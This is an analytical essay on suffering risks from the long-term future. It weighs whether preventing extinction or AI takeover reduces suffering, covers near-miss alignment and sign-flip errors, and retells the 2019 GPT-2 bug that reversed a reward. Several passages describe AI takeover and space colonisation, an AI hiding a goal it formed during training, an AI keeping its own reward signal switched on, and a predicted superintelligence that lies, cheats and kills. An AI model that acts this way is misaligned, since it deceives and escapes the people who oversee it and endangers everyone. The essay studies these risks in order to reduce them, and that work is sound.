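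DiGiovanni thinks it may be promising, even from a suffering-focused perspective, to prevent the catastrophes that would leave survivors but do the most damage to global cooperation. He doubts that people who choose projects for their effect on extinction will happen to choose the best ones for preventing these catastrophes.

Gloor is slightly more confident about work that only makes recovery more likely. It increases the chance of colonisation by a civilisation that may be worse than ours, so he considers it negative on downside-focused views, leaving aside moral uncertainty and cooperation with other people. Few real projects have only this effect. Alternative foods for use when ordinary farming fails, for instance, might even prevent the collapse, or they might speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway and let it start from a higher and perhaps safer level.

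### Aliens and later species

If no humans survived, some other life on Earth probably would, unless the cause was an AI, certain kinds of nanotechnology or a cosmic disaster. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that another species would have hundreds of millions of years to develop technology and leave the planet. If aliens exist, they might also settle this region of space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect either kind of successor to do worse than humans by our standards. Our values after ideal reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are likely to share more of them than either successor would. Several readers of a draft disagreed because they expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human.

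This argument should influence pessimists about the human future more than optimists. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that a successor would produce less happiness and suffering in total than humans would, and a worse ratio of happiness to suffering. The table uses invented amounts, in which the successor's total is 80% of humanity's and its ratio is half as good. The 30% chance that a successor appears is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own guess for colonisation by non-humans after human extinction.

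| | Humans colonise | A successor colonises | Preventing extinction, if nobody would follow | Preventing extinction, with a 30% chance of a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 50 − 100 = −50 | 24 − 96 = −72 | −50 | −28.4 |
| Optimist | 100 − 50 = +50 | 60 − 60 = 0 | +50 | +50 |

The possibility of a successor makes preventing extinction look less bad to the pessimist, but not good. As DiGiovanni notes, it would be good only if the successor were more than 1/p times as bad as humanity, where p is the chance that a successor appears. If that chance were 30%, the successor would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. Another species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and aliens might need billions, by which time they could reach less of the universe. If the delay halved the region they could settle, then at the same 30% chance they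 would have to be more than about 6.7 times as bad as humanity would be in a region of the same size.

The chance of a successor could be much higher or lower than 30%. If the universe looks empty because intelligent life is extremely rare, the figure should be much lower. Models by the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Lukas Finnveden imply a high figure.

A successor also slightly changes the earlier calculation about recovery, because one might appear if the survivors never rebuilt. Suppose it has a 30% chance of appearing in that case and would cause as much suffering as humanity. The break-even point for the rebuilt civilisation then falls from 1.25 to about 1.18 if the chance of recovery is 80%, and from 1.08 to about 1.05 if it is 93%.

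Nobody knows how compassionate aliens would be, since humans are the only technological species we have observed. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, to some extent, to animals. They have also built factory farms and committed genocide, and the anthropologist Richard Wrangham considers them unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that a species better at coordinating, such as intelligent ants, might be less likely to lose control of AI, though they don't put much weight on guesses this specific. They also accept that aliens' goals might differ so much from ours that we would often consider their colonisation close to neutral. DiGiovanni doubts that this difference would make alien colonisation much less bad than human colonisation, because he thinks suffering requires far fewer conditions than the things many people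 value.

The civilisations that colonise most of space may also be unusual. In a discussion of DiGiovanni's essay, a reader suggested that civilisations that value life regardless of its quality would settle more space than those that expand only if the inhabitants will live well. DiGiovanni found this reasonable, but suggested that evolution might be unable to produce creatures so single-minded about spreading life. He also agreed that such aliens would not necessarily be a reason for humans to go into space, because fighting them could cause even more suffering.

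Humanity might also relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that humanity would relieve more suffering than it deliberately creates, but DiGiovanni thinks their ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending is far too high. He puts it at 10 to 1 at most, which reverses their result. He counts the possibility of relief in favour of survival, but thinks the chance that humanity would relieve more suffering than it causes is too low to settle the matter.

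Some existing suffering could take very strange forms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention the possibilities that basic physical processes have experiences, that our universe is a simulation whose inhabitants can affect the world outside it, and that humans could strike bargains with distant civilisations without communicating with them. They expect most of the value to come from possibilities that nobody has thought of. Tomasik fears that people who came to care about suffering in physics would probably increase it while trying to help. The possibility of undiscovered suffering is therefore a weak reason to want humanity to survive, since anyone able to relieve it could also add to it.

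### An AI that replaces humanity

A takeover by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would advance technology, whereas a nuclear war would set it back. The AI could pursue almost any goal more effectively with more energy and raw material. Gloor therefore expects an unaligned superintelligence to colonise space in most cases, though maybe not all. Its goals might then stay the same for millions or even billions of years.

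Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence could either cause s-risks or prevent them. It might become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A singleton that cared about suffering could avoid causing it and stop others from doing so.

Such control might be valuable because competition can produce suffering even if nobody wants it. Bostrom imagined an economy of minds copied from human brains and run on computers, where most of these minds work without rest. If anxious or unhappy minds turned out to be the most productive, competition would favour them. Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that he is relying on a coincidence between the economy's needs and the workers' welfare. A compassionate singleton could prevent the misery even without that coincidence.

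An AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to prevent it and might create a great deal of its own. This would be instrumental suffering, a by-product of pursuing some other goal. One possible source is the workers the AI might build to manage a region of space, such as robots, or programs that supervise, plan and do research. Pain guides behaviour in a wide range of animals, which Sotala and Gloor take as a sign that pain may be the simplest way to guide it. If the AI found pain the most efficient way to control its workers, it would have no reason to spare them. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but an AI without equals would not need it.

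The workers might also have little happiness to make up for their pain. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away from a threat, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills, friendships and other resources over time. On this theory, an AI that gave its workers everything they needed for the job, and wanted to keep control of them, might need them to feel fear but not joy. But the theory describes living creatures, and nobody knows whether it would apply to artificial minds.

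Detailed simulations are another possible source of suffering. An AI might simulate people to learn about psychology or society, then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life, as the scientists of a spacefaring humanity might. The AI's aim would be to work out how often intelligent life arises and whether it should expect to meet rivals. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer "mind crime".

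AIs might also come into conflict while competing for control of Earth or when they met in space. One might create suffering minds, or threaten to, to extort an opponent that cared about them. This wouldn't work on an opponent that was indifferent to suffering, so the main targets would be compassionate AIs or aliens. But a conflict between two indifferent AIs could still cause suffering as a by-product. Each would have to predict the other's moves and react quickly, and Gloor thinks minds capable of suffering plausibly develop under these conditions. He suggests that a future with many competing AIs may contain more such minds than a future with one AI in charge.

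Sotala and Gloor divide the possible outcomes into three overlapping kinds:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population suffers so severely that, at some point in time, this exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones even when counted over the whole of history.

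A classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two if enough happiness came with it or after it, but not the third. An indifferent AI with a miserable workforce could bring about any of the three.

### Would random goals need many minds?

Some people expect an unaligned AI to create few minds or none. A typical random goal doesn't involve minds. An AI that maximises paperclips would turn most of its material into paperclips and the machines that make them, and might need only a few programs complex enough to feel anything. The argument for near-neutral aliens therefore also applies to AI, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz make it for both.

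Minds built for work might feel much less than minds built for happiness. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Only part of that energy supports conscious experience, and only a fraction of that part supports the most intense moments. A designer who cared only about getting work done would have no reason to increase these shares.

The evidence from evolution is also weaker than it looks. Evolution can only modify animals that already exist, so the prevalence of pain shows that it works in nervous systems, but not that it is the most efficient method for an engineer who can start from scratch.

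Gloor replies that an AI pursuing any goal across a large part of the universe would carry out an astronomical amount of goal-directed activity. He expects this to involve vast amounts of both happiness and suffering on average, even though many individual AIs might create little of either. He thinks the expected suffering would be large even if there were only a 5% chance that computers can suffer, because the number of possible minds is so great.

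That 5% matters less when comparing an AI with a human civilisation. Both would probably rely heavily on computers, so if computers cannot suffer, the estimated suffering falls for both. Humans might still spread wild animals or other biological life, in which case human colonisation would look worse than the AI's.

The comparison depends more on which kinds of program can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI is likely to run huge numbers of them. A human civilisation might run similar ones without noticing that they suffer, but it could come to care about them. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a particular way for a mind to represent itself, the AI might run few programs that can suffer, while humans might create many because they want companions, descendants and lifelike characters.

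Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human civilisation uses 10% of its resources to run minds and 1% of those minds suffer, while an AI civilisation uses 0.1% of its resources to run minds and half of them suffer. If the two civilisations are equally large and the suffering is equally intense, the AI civilisation causes half as much suffering as the human one, even though its minds are 50 times as likely to suffer. If it used 0.4% of its resources to run minds, it would cause twice as much suffering as the human one.

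Sotala and Gloor stress that an indifferent AI's workers could suffer far more than the inhabitants of an advanced human civilisation, where people would want to help one another, while people who expect random goals to be nearly neutral stress how few minds the AI would need. DiGiovanni refers to Tomasik's discussion of AI successors and concludes, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would plausibly cause slightly less suffering in space than humans would.

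Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that nearly all moral views would prefer colonisation inspired by human values to colonisation by an AI with arbitrary goals. Anyone who values happiness can easily accept this, because humans might build minds designed for happiness. Sotala and Gloor note that an uncompassionate singleton could prevent this. But for someone who counts only suffering, the lost happiness is no reason to think the AI's future would be worse.

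### Why AI is a special case

The break-even points for the three successors differ greatly. The table's figure for AI assumes that an AI that replaced humanity would almost certainly colonise space.

| Successor | Chance that it colonises space | Suffering needed to break even, compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A rebuilt human civilisation | 80% to 93% after a collapse | 1.08 to 1.25 times |
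| Aliens or a later species | 30% after human extinction | 3.3 times |
| An unaligned AI | Close to 100% after a takeover | Slightly more than 1 times |

From a downside-focused perspective, the possible benefit of an ordinary extinction is that nobody colonises space. If an expanding AI takes over, people die but the AI colonises space anyway, and it may not care about suffering at all. Someone with this view who is unenthusiastic about preventing pandemics can therefore still have a strong reason to prevent an AI takeover.

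Brauner and Grosse-Holz test this by constructing the moral view that would be most sceptical of preventing extinction. Someone with this view would focus strongly on avoiding bad outcomes, be unlikely to change their mind, and reject some values most people hold on reflection. They would probably find targeted work against other extinction risks unexciting or neutral, with a lot of uncertainty. Work to prevent extinction by misaligned AI would probably still look good to them, because such an AI would also colonise space.

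If a takeover wouldn't leave the universe empty, this person has one less objection to preventing it. But if DiGiovanni's tentative guess is right and the AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans, preventing the takeover would slightly increase expected suffering. A stronger case for preventing it depends on what people would do with advanced AI if they kept control of it. Gloor thinks an AI with compassionate goals could prevent most instrumental suffering, for instance by using less detailed simulations or choosing slightly less efficient workers that were happy most of the time.

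To see how much depends on this, suppose that an unaligned AI would cause 100 units of suffering. A human civilisation would cause 10 if it used AI compassionately and 150 if it was careless. If c is the chance that it would be compassionate, its expected suffering is

10c + 150(1 − c) = 150 − 140c

This is less than 100 if c is above about 36%. The numbers are invented, but they show why someone could expect careless humans to cause more suffering than an unaligned AI and still want to prevent a takeover.

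They also treat every unaligned AI as equally bad. An AI whose designers almost succeeded in giving it human values might create far more minds than one with random goals, and might treat them far worse than its designers intended.

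## Can an almost-aligned AI be worse than an unaligned one?

An almost-aligned AI could in principle be worse, because an AI whose goals are closer to human values is also more likely to create minds that can suffer. An unaligned AI would create minds only as a means to some other goal, such as making more paperclips. An AI with roughly human values might create them for their own sake, since people value happiness, friendship, children and other things that need a mind. If its idea of a good life were slightly wrong, it could create an enormous number of bad lives.

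In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this a near miss and refers readers to an explanation that Althaus gave in 2014. He uses the phrase in its everyday sense of falling just short of success, but in accident reports it usually means an incident that nearly caused harm.

### Minds that go slightly wrong

How much suffering an AI causes depends on how many minds it creates, what share of them suffer, and how badly. A crude version of human values may be enough to make an AI create minds, but the AI would need a much more detailed version to make those minds happy. As alignment improves, the number of minds may therefore rise well before the share that suffer falls.

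Tomasik illustrates this with a scenario he calls MisconfiguredMinds. People ask a very powerful AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but it slightly misinterprets "happy minds" and builds brains that are a little abnormal. These creatures might suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the AI isn't aiming at suffering, it would produce far less of it from the same resources than an AI with a sign flip, an error that makes a system minimise what its designers meant it to maximise. But a universe full of mentally ill creatures would still be terrible.

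The instruction to create as many minds as possible contributes as much to this disaster as the mistake does. A classical utilitarian AI would probably fill space with happy minds. Tomasik points out that an AI with negative utilitarian goals would have no reason to do so, and would therefore avoid this particular disaster.

Wider moral concern could also make an AI's mistakes worse. Tomasik writes that a cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer that could simulate one human might be able to simulate about 28 cows. If a cow's experiences matter a tenth as much as a human's, the 28 cows matter 2.8 times as much as the one human, and an AI that wanted to create as much happiness as possible would choose cows. If it made a mistake in creating their minds, the result would be 2.8 times as bad as the same mistake with humans. Concern for digital minds could have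 a larger effect, because the same resources could probably support far more digital minds than biological creatures, which need physical space to live.

People sometimes cause near misses too. In some Buddhist communities, a tradition of freeing doomed animals has turned into a trade in which hunters trap birds so that customers can pay to release them, then often trap them again. This trade exists only because people care about animals. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he doubts that this has to remain true when the possible harm is much larger.

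He also concedes that MisconfiguredMinds is probably too simple. It requires an AI that can build minds across many galaxies but is wrong about what makes them happy, or indifferent to it. The mistake also has to cause misery, although an abnormal mind might just as well feel nothing, or be happy in some unplanned way.

### The hump-shaped curve

Tomasik compares near-miss risk with the Laffer curve, which relates tax revenue to the tax rate. A rate of 0% raises no revenue, and a rate of 100% raises very little because people stop earning taxable income, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. If nobody did any alignment research and the result was something like a paperclip maximiser, the risk of a near miss would be about zero. It would also be zero if the research succeeded perfectly. There is some risk between these extremes, so it must also peak somewhere. More research raises the risk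 before the peak and lowers it afterwards.

A toy model shows how hard it would be to find the peak. Let a stand for progress on alignment, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Suppose that the number of minds an AI creates is proportional to a, and that the share of them that suffer is 1 − a. Then

Near-miss suffering = a × (1 − a)

This is zero at both ends and highest at a = 0.5. If the share that suffer is (1 − a)² instead, the peak moves to a = 1/3. If the number of minds grows with a² and the share that suffer is again 1 − a, the peak moves to a = 2/3. At a = 0.5, further progress would therefore reduce near-miss suffering in the first variant and increase it in the second. Nobody can measure a or say which formula is closest to the truth.

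The hump also leaves out every other source of suffering. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unaligned AI would cause 100 units of suffering and a near miss would cause 60. Research that moved ten percentage points of probability from the unaligned AI to the near miss would make near misses more common but lower expected suffering by 4 units. If a near miss would cause 300 units, the same research would raise expected suffering by 20. So even someone who cared only about suffering could not decide whether more research was good just by knowing which side of the hump we are on.

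Tomasik gives two reasons to doubt that near misses are worse overall. An AI that has absorbed much of human morality might avoid the worst kinds of agony, such as torture or being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate both if that helped its calculations. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer sentient minds than a fully aligned AI would. That might mean less suffering, especially if the aligned AI had inherited some of humanity's crueller impulses.

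On the other hand, sign flips and similar errors could be so destructive that even a small chance of them would make near misses the most dangerous category. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. He thinks people worried about near misses can probably do more good by promoting research on how to avoid them than by trying to change the total amount of alignment research. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists research into AI designs with a lower risk of near misses among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks.

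Partial success can also do harm for commercial reasons. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which an AI system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it, but too unsafe for society to benefit. The developer goes ahead because other people bear part of the harm. This problem could arise even with systems that never create minds, and it gives people with no special concern about suffering a reason to doubt that every improvement in alignment makes the world better.

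### "Aligned-ish" AI

Gloor uses "aligned-ish" for all outcomes that alignment work makes more likely. These include the very good outcomes researchers are aiming for and the neutral or very bad ones they might cause by accident, and some of the bad ones can happen even when the engineering works.

An AI might faithfully serve cruel or incompetent people. Its controllers could follow an ideology of hatred toward some group, or they could make a philosophical or strategic mistake that a powerful AI then acts on. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* uses the term "bad principal problem" for cases where an AI's controller wants to misuse it. Better alignment makes this problem worse because it makes the AI more useful to the person misusing it.

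The controllers may not need to be cruel themselves. Gloor imagines a distorted form of libertarianism that gives everyone an astronomical share of the universe to use as they like. If 10 billion people equally divided 10 million galaxies of 100 billion stars each, everyone, including sadists, would get 100 million stars. Even an overwhelmingly kind society could permit vast suffering if it refused to interfere with what people did on their own property.

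Tomasik regards human psychology as a partial safeguard, since human brains are similar and few people would want to create as much suffering as possible. But he also worries about ordinary vengefulness and traditional religious values, pointing out that many Christians and Muslims have long accepted eternal torture as just.

People with good intentions might also lock in an AI's definition of suffering too early. For example, they might leave out digital minds as simple as insects, then decide after more thought that such minds matter. An unaligned AI would ignore these minds too, but Gloor worries that an AI with human values would be more likely to create them, because people value sentience and things that tend to accompany it. It might simulate nature for its beauty without regard for the simulated animals, or fill virtual worlds with characters complex enough to suffer.

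The designers could also specify a utopian goal badly. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an outcome that satisfies the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. An AI might also search for solutions so unlike anything in its training that the measure of success it had learned no longer matched what people wanted. MisconfiguredMinds is a failure of this kind. Gloor expects most such failures to cause about as much suffering as a typical unaligned AI would. He worries about the exceptions because an AI that is trying to create happy minds may be more likely to produce a dystopia when it fails than an AI with a random goal. He leaves the question for future research.

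### Flawed values, faithfully copied

Better engineering can help with a badly specified goal, but not if the AI does exactly what people intended and their intentions were bad. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jon Leighton and David Veldran (2026) argue that policymakers have largely overlooked this danger. They warn that technical alignment with society's present values "would risk preserving and amplifying our present moral blind spots", and perhaps making them permanent.

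Leighton and Veldran sort the ways AI could cause suffering into human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. In the last category, an AI might expand factory farming, spread wild animals, or copy human lives that contain severe, chronic suffering. It might pursue measures of success that leave out suffering. It might also create digital suffering as a by-product or a weapon in a conflict.

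An AI could increase suffering without any technical error. If it correctly learned that people want cheap meat, it might build many more factory farms, whereas an AI that killed everyone through a technical error would probably leave none running. Fixing technical errors brings an AI closer to what people want, which would make matters worse in this case. The AI would improve only if people changed what they wanted or if it cared about more than satisfying them.

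The distinction is less clear in practice. People hold conflicting values, and many who buy cheap meat also object to cruelty. If an AI gave them the meat and ignored the objection, it would be hard to say whether it had copied their values or misread them. Someone who thinks people's real values are the ones they would hold after careful reflection would call it a misreading. Leighton and Veldran are concerned with society's current values and practices.

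In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad are equally doubtful that human preferences are a safe target, because of humanity's moral record. They think that aligning AI with these preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also discuss arguments that natural selection has shaped some of our values in a way that undermines them. For example, people may favour their own group because this helped their ancestors survive, which is a poor reason to think that outsiders matter less.

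Leighton and Veldran want governments and developers to prioritize preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep powerful AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally. Human control preserves option value, which would be lost if today's values were locked into an AI. But human control is much less attractive if the people in control are the cruel or incompetent ones Gloor describes. The three categories come without probabilities, so they show that an accurately aligned AI could cause great suffering, but not how likely this is or whether an unaligned AI would cause less.

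### Would better aim help?

Tomasik's curve starts with an AI that nobody has tried to align with human values, so its relevance depends on how realistic that starting point is. If every developer will at least partly align their AI anyway, we may already be past the part of the curve where more alignment increases expected suffering.

Michael St. Jules (2021), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, noted that safety work also makes human extinction less likely, and that some futures in which AI kills everyone might contain little suffering. He asked how people weighed this against the suffering the work was supposed to prevent.

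The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes answered by comparing AI alignment to darts. The bullseye is an AI that tries to do what people want, and it scores very well because almost everyone wants peace and prosperity. The rest of the board represents AIs with goals vaguely resembling what their programmers intended. Some of these areas score very negatively, because a goal that involves human welfare can go wrong in ways that produce suffering. A dart that misses the board is an AI with a random goal, which scores zero because it would have no interest in creating minds.

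In this analogy, a thrower who always misses the board might do harm by improving just enough to hit its edge. Byrnes accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend, whether or not they have heard of alignment research. He expects the obvious techniques to hit the board but not the bullseye. Alignment research would then mostly move darts from the outer parts of the board towards its centre.

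Byrnes said he had a conflict of interest and that his argument depended partly on the kind of AI he works on and considers most likely. Other researchers worry about an AI that develops a goal of its own during training and hides it. Even after a reasonable effort to prevent this, the AI could end up with a more or less random goal, such as wanting everything in its field of view to be white, and would still be far from aligned.

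St. Jules was not convinced that most attempts to align an AI would come close, or that getting closer would reduce suffering if they did. He saw a continuum between random goals and perfect alignment, and asked why an effect present at one end should stop before the other. A more closely aligned AI might still create more sentient beings, and its conflicts with other AIs might still lead to more suffering. Human survival could have the same effect if people made minds that an AI alone would not have created.

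Whether Byrnes's argument works depends on where the worst areas are. Suppose the bullseye represents 1 unit of suffering, the ring around it 100, and the rest of the board 20. The table shows three throwers who never miss the board. All the figures are invented.

| Thrower | Bullseye | Inner ring | Rest of the board | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 20% | 70% | 34.1 |
| Better | 20% | 50% | 30% | 56.2 |
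| Excellent | 80% | 18% | 2% | 19.2 |

Going from poor to better aim increases expected suffering here, even though twice as many darts hit the bullseye. If the two rings swapped values, the same improvement would reduce expected suffering from 74.1 to 40.2. Byrnes therefore has to assume both that we will hit the board and that either the worst outcomes lie mostly towards its edge or our aim will become good enough to avoid the dangerous ring.

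He did explain why a mistake near human values might be so bad. Minds that suffer are a very specific arrangement of matter, which an AI with a random goal would almost never aim to create, but an AI that understands suffering well enough to minimise it is only a small error away from maximising it. This supports St. Jules's worry about the inner ring. Byrnes later agreed that an AI aligned with the full range of human values would face sign flips and threats from rival AIs, two dangers that other kinds of AI would not face. Even perfect alignment would not protect it from the threats. Byrnes still expected alignment research to reduce these risks on balance, and thought sign flips were less of a problem than they sound, at least in the designs he studies.

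Byrnes's score of zero for missing the board is also open to dispute. Sotala and Gloor argue that an indifferent AI might create suffering workers or simulations as a means to almost any goal. If so, missing the board deserves a negative score, and the case for better aim is stronger than Byrnes assumed.

### Extinction or a bad survival?

People also disagree about whether a failed attempt at alignment would leave anyone alive. Some people who discuss alignment online think most failures would end in a universe without people. An AI might pursue a stand-in for what its designers wanted, such as keeping its own reward signal switched on, or a process with completely alien goals might emerge inside the AI and take control. People are complicated to specify, so even a slightly wrong goal is unlikely to require them.

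Others think alignment is a tiny target, and that narrowly missing it would be much worse than missing it widely. An AI that narrowly missed would have learned enough to keep people alive but would deprive them of something essential. In their view, getting an AI to preserve people is much easier than getting it to preserve everything they need.

Suppose that an aligned AI always keeps people alive. Let p be the chance of alignment, and q the chance that people survive a misaligned AI. If people do survive, the chance that they are living under a misaligned AI is

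(1 − p) × q / [(1 − p) × q + p]

The table works this out for three sets of invented numbers.

| Chance of alignment (p) | Chance of surviving a misaligned AI (q) | Chance that survivors live under a misaligned AI | Overall chance of surviving under a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 9.9% |

Someone who thinks alignment is fairly likely and survival without it very unlikely will expect any survivors to fare well, while someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard, but that an AI could spare people without being fully aligned, will expect them to fare badly. Expected suffering, however, depends on the overall chance that people survive and fare badly, shown in the last column, and on how bad their lives would be. That chance is almost the same in the first two rows, even though survivors' prospects are very different.

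Extinction wouldn't rule out a near miss either. An AI that set out to fill the universe with happy creatures might kill everyone now alive to make room for them, then get the new creatures' minds wrong. People who expect failed alignment to end in extinction have an answer to fears about captive humans, but they need a further argument that the AI would not create other minds. The complexity of humans is a reason to think a random mistake would not produce them, but it is weaker evidence that such a mistake would not produce simpler minds that can suffer.

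### Evidence from current AI models

In 2021 Byrnes predicted that developers would get AI to aim at something close to human goals. Developers' accounts of how they train AI support his prediction, at least for the models that exist now. A language model first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Three researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that to predict text accurately, a model has to be able to produce realistic human dialogue and stories. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in this way, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

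Anthropic also gives Claude a written account of the values it should have, called a "constitution", and published a new version in January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes the document as central to a training method in which the model uses its principles to criticise and revise its own answers. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the document to write training material for later models, including conversations, examples of good responses and rankings of possible responses. A spokesperson told Fortune that to exercise good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways.

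A model trained like this is unlikely to start out with a goal as remote from human concerns as paperclips. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default because so much of its training data is human text. The left-hand end of Tomasik's curve therefore seems a less realistic description of where AI development would go without dedicated alignment research. We can infer much less from this about whether further progress leads towards the peak or away from it.

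Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, which would be a technical miss, and that the ideals themselves may be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's statement that parts of its thinking may later look "deeply wrong in retrospect". Anthropic intends to keep revising the document, which reduces the danger of locking in a mistake as long as people can still retrain the models. This is one company's description of its own products, and it is better evidence of the company's aims than of what a much more capable model would do.

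The abilities of current models also make one version of MisconfiguredMinds less plausible. According to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, GPT-4 could already judge whether outcomes were good or bad in much the way people do. A far more capable AI would be unlikely to misunderstand the word "happy" and fill the universe with depressed creatures as a result. But an AI can know what people mean without caring about it. Tomasik agrees that a powerful AI would eventually understand what its designers had intended, but he worries that it could pursue something slightly different anyway.

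Byrnes does not expect the reassuring features of current models to last. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that today's language models are not ruthless because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless either. He thinks a superintelligence would have to get its abilities by searching for whatever actions best achieve a goal. Without a technical breakthrough, he expects that such an AI would lie, cheat and kill whenever this was useful, and that everyone would then die.

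His prediction is mainly about how a superintelligence would pursue its goals, and it allows for goals that still resemble human ones. One of his examples is an AI with such a goal. It starts from the idea that it is good for people to be happy, ends up maximising the probability that they are, and drugs them by force.

A commenter on the essay objected that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals even if further training made it much better at pursuing them. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, another commenter described an account in which large amounts of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, distort a model's existing character instead of replacing it. A superintelligence produced this way might care about people and other minds in a distorted way, and would be closer to a near miss than to a paperclip maximiser. If Byrnes is right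 that the most capable systems will outgrow imitation altogether, the influence of human text may fade, and their goals could end up much further from ours.

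## Could an error make an AI pursue the opposite of its goal?

Such an error has already happened on a small scale. In 2019, a programming error at OpenAI trained a language model to write the kind of text that human raters scored lowest. People who worry about these errors, known as sign flips, are concerned about them happening in far more powerful systems.

Tomasik calls this scenario SignFlip in his essay on Reducing Suffering. Let V be a number that measures how good the world is by human standards, assuming human values are coherent enough for such a number to exist. In this scenario, an AI represents V accurately and people tell it to maximise V, but a single error puts a minus sign in front of V. Maximising −V is the same as minimising V, so the AI fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

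A cosmic ray could cause the error by changing a single bit in the computer's memory, though error-correcting memory could deal with that. Tomasik is slightly more worried about human mistakes, and recalls getting physics problems wrong in college because of a minus sign. People make similar errors in words. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into Podesta's account. The staffer later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Leaving out two letters reversed his meaning, which did harm that a reply of gibberish would not have done.

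### Why accuracy makes it worse

A sign flip does more damage the more accurately the AI represents V. The table compares three things an AI might measure.

| What the AI measures | Result of maximising it | Result of minimising it |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | Space full of smiling dolls | No faces |
| Happiness | Vast numbers of happy minds | No happy minds |
| Happiness minus suffering | Vast numbers of happy minds | Vast numbers of minds in agony |

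The first measure is too crude to produce either paradise or agony. The third is closest to what most people care about, and only it would give a reversed AI a reason to create suffering. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for "positive utilitarianism", the view that happiness matters and suffering does not. Switching from negative to classical utilitarianism would not help, because a universe of pure agony is the worst outcome under both.

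Efforts to widen moral concern have the same problem. If they persuaded everyone that insects matter, and an AI learned this value before an error reversed its goal, the AI would have a reason to torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches.

Existing software can also use knowledge of what is harmful either to avoid harm or to cause it. When a drug-discovery company deliberately set its software to look for dangerous molecules, the software took less than six hours to propose one of the most potent known chemical warfare agents, along with many candidates it rated deadlier.

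### The GPT-2 bug

OpenAI made the error in an early attempt to train a language model on human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Raters read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a second model, the reward model, to give any continuation a score r. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write continuations that scored highly.

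High scores alone would have ruined its English. When the researchers trained a model for positive sentiment without any other constraint, it wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's writing moved away from that of the original model:

Total reward = r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gibberish gets a large penalty because the original model would almost never write it.

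A change to the code then introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The formula suggests why this mattered. The penalty is part of the total reward, so flipping only the total's sign would reward unnatural text. Flipping the penalty's sign as well makes it a penalty again, so the model earns the most reward for natural English with the lowest possible score. The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

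| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended reward (r − penalty) | Total reward flipped (−r + penalty) | Penalty flipped as well (−r − penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and fluent | 2 | 1 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 20 | −21 | **21** | −19 |

The model learns to write whatever has the highest number in the column, shown in bold. With both flips, that is the explicit text. To keep such text out, raters had instructions to treat it as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the reward model learned to score it lower than sad text. After the flips, the model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it had to continue.

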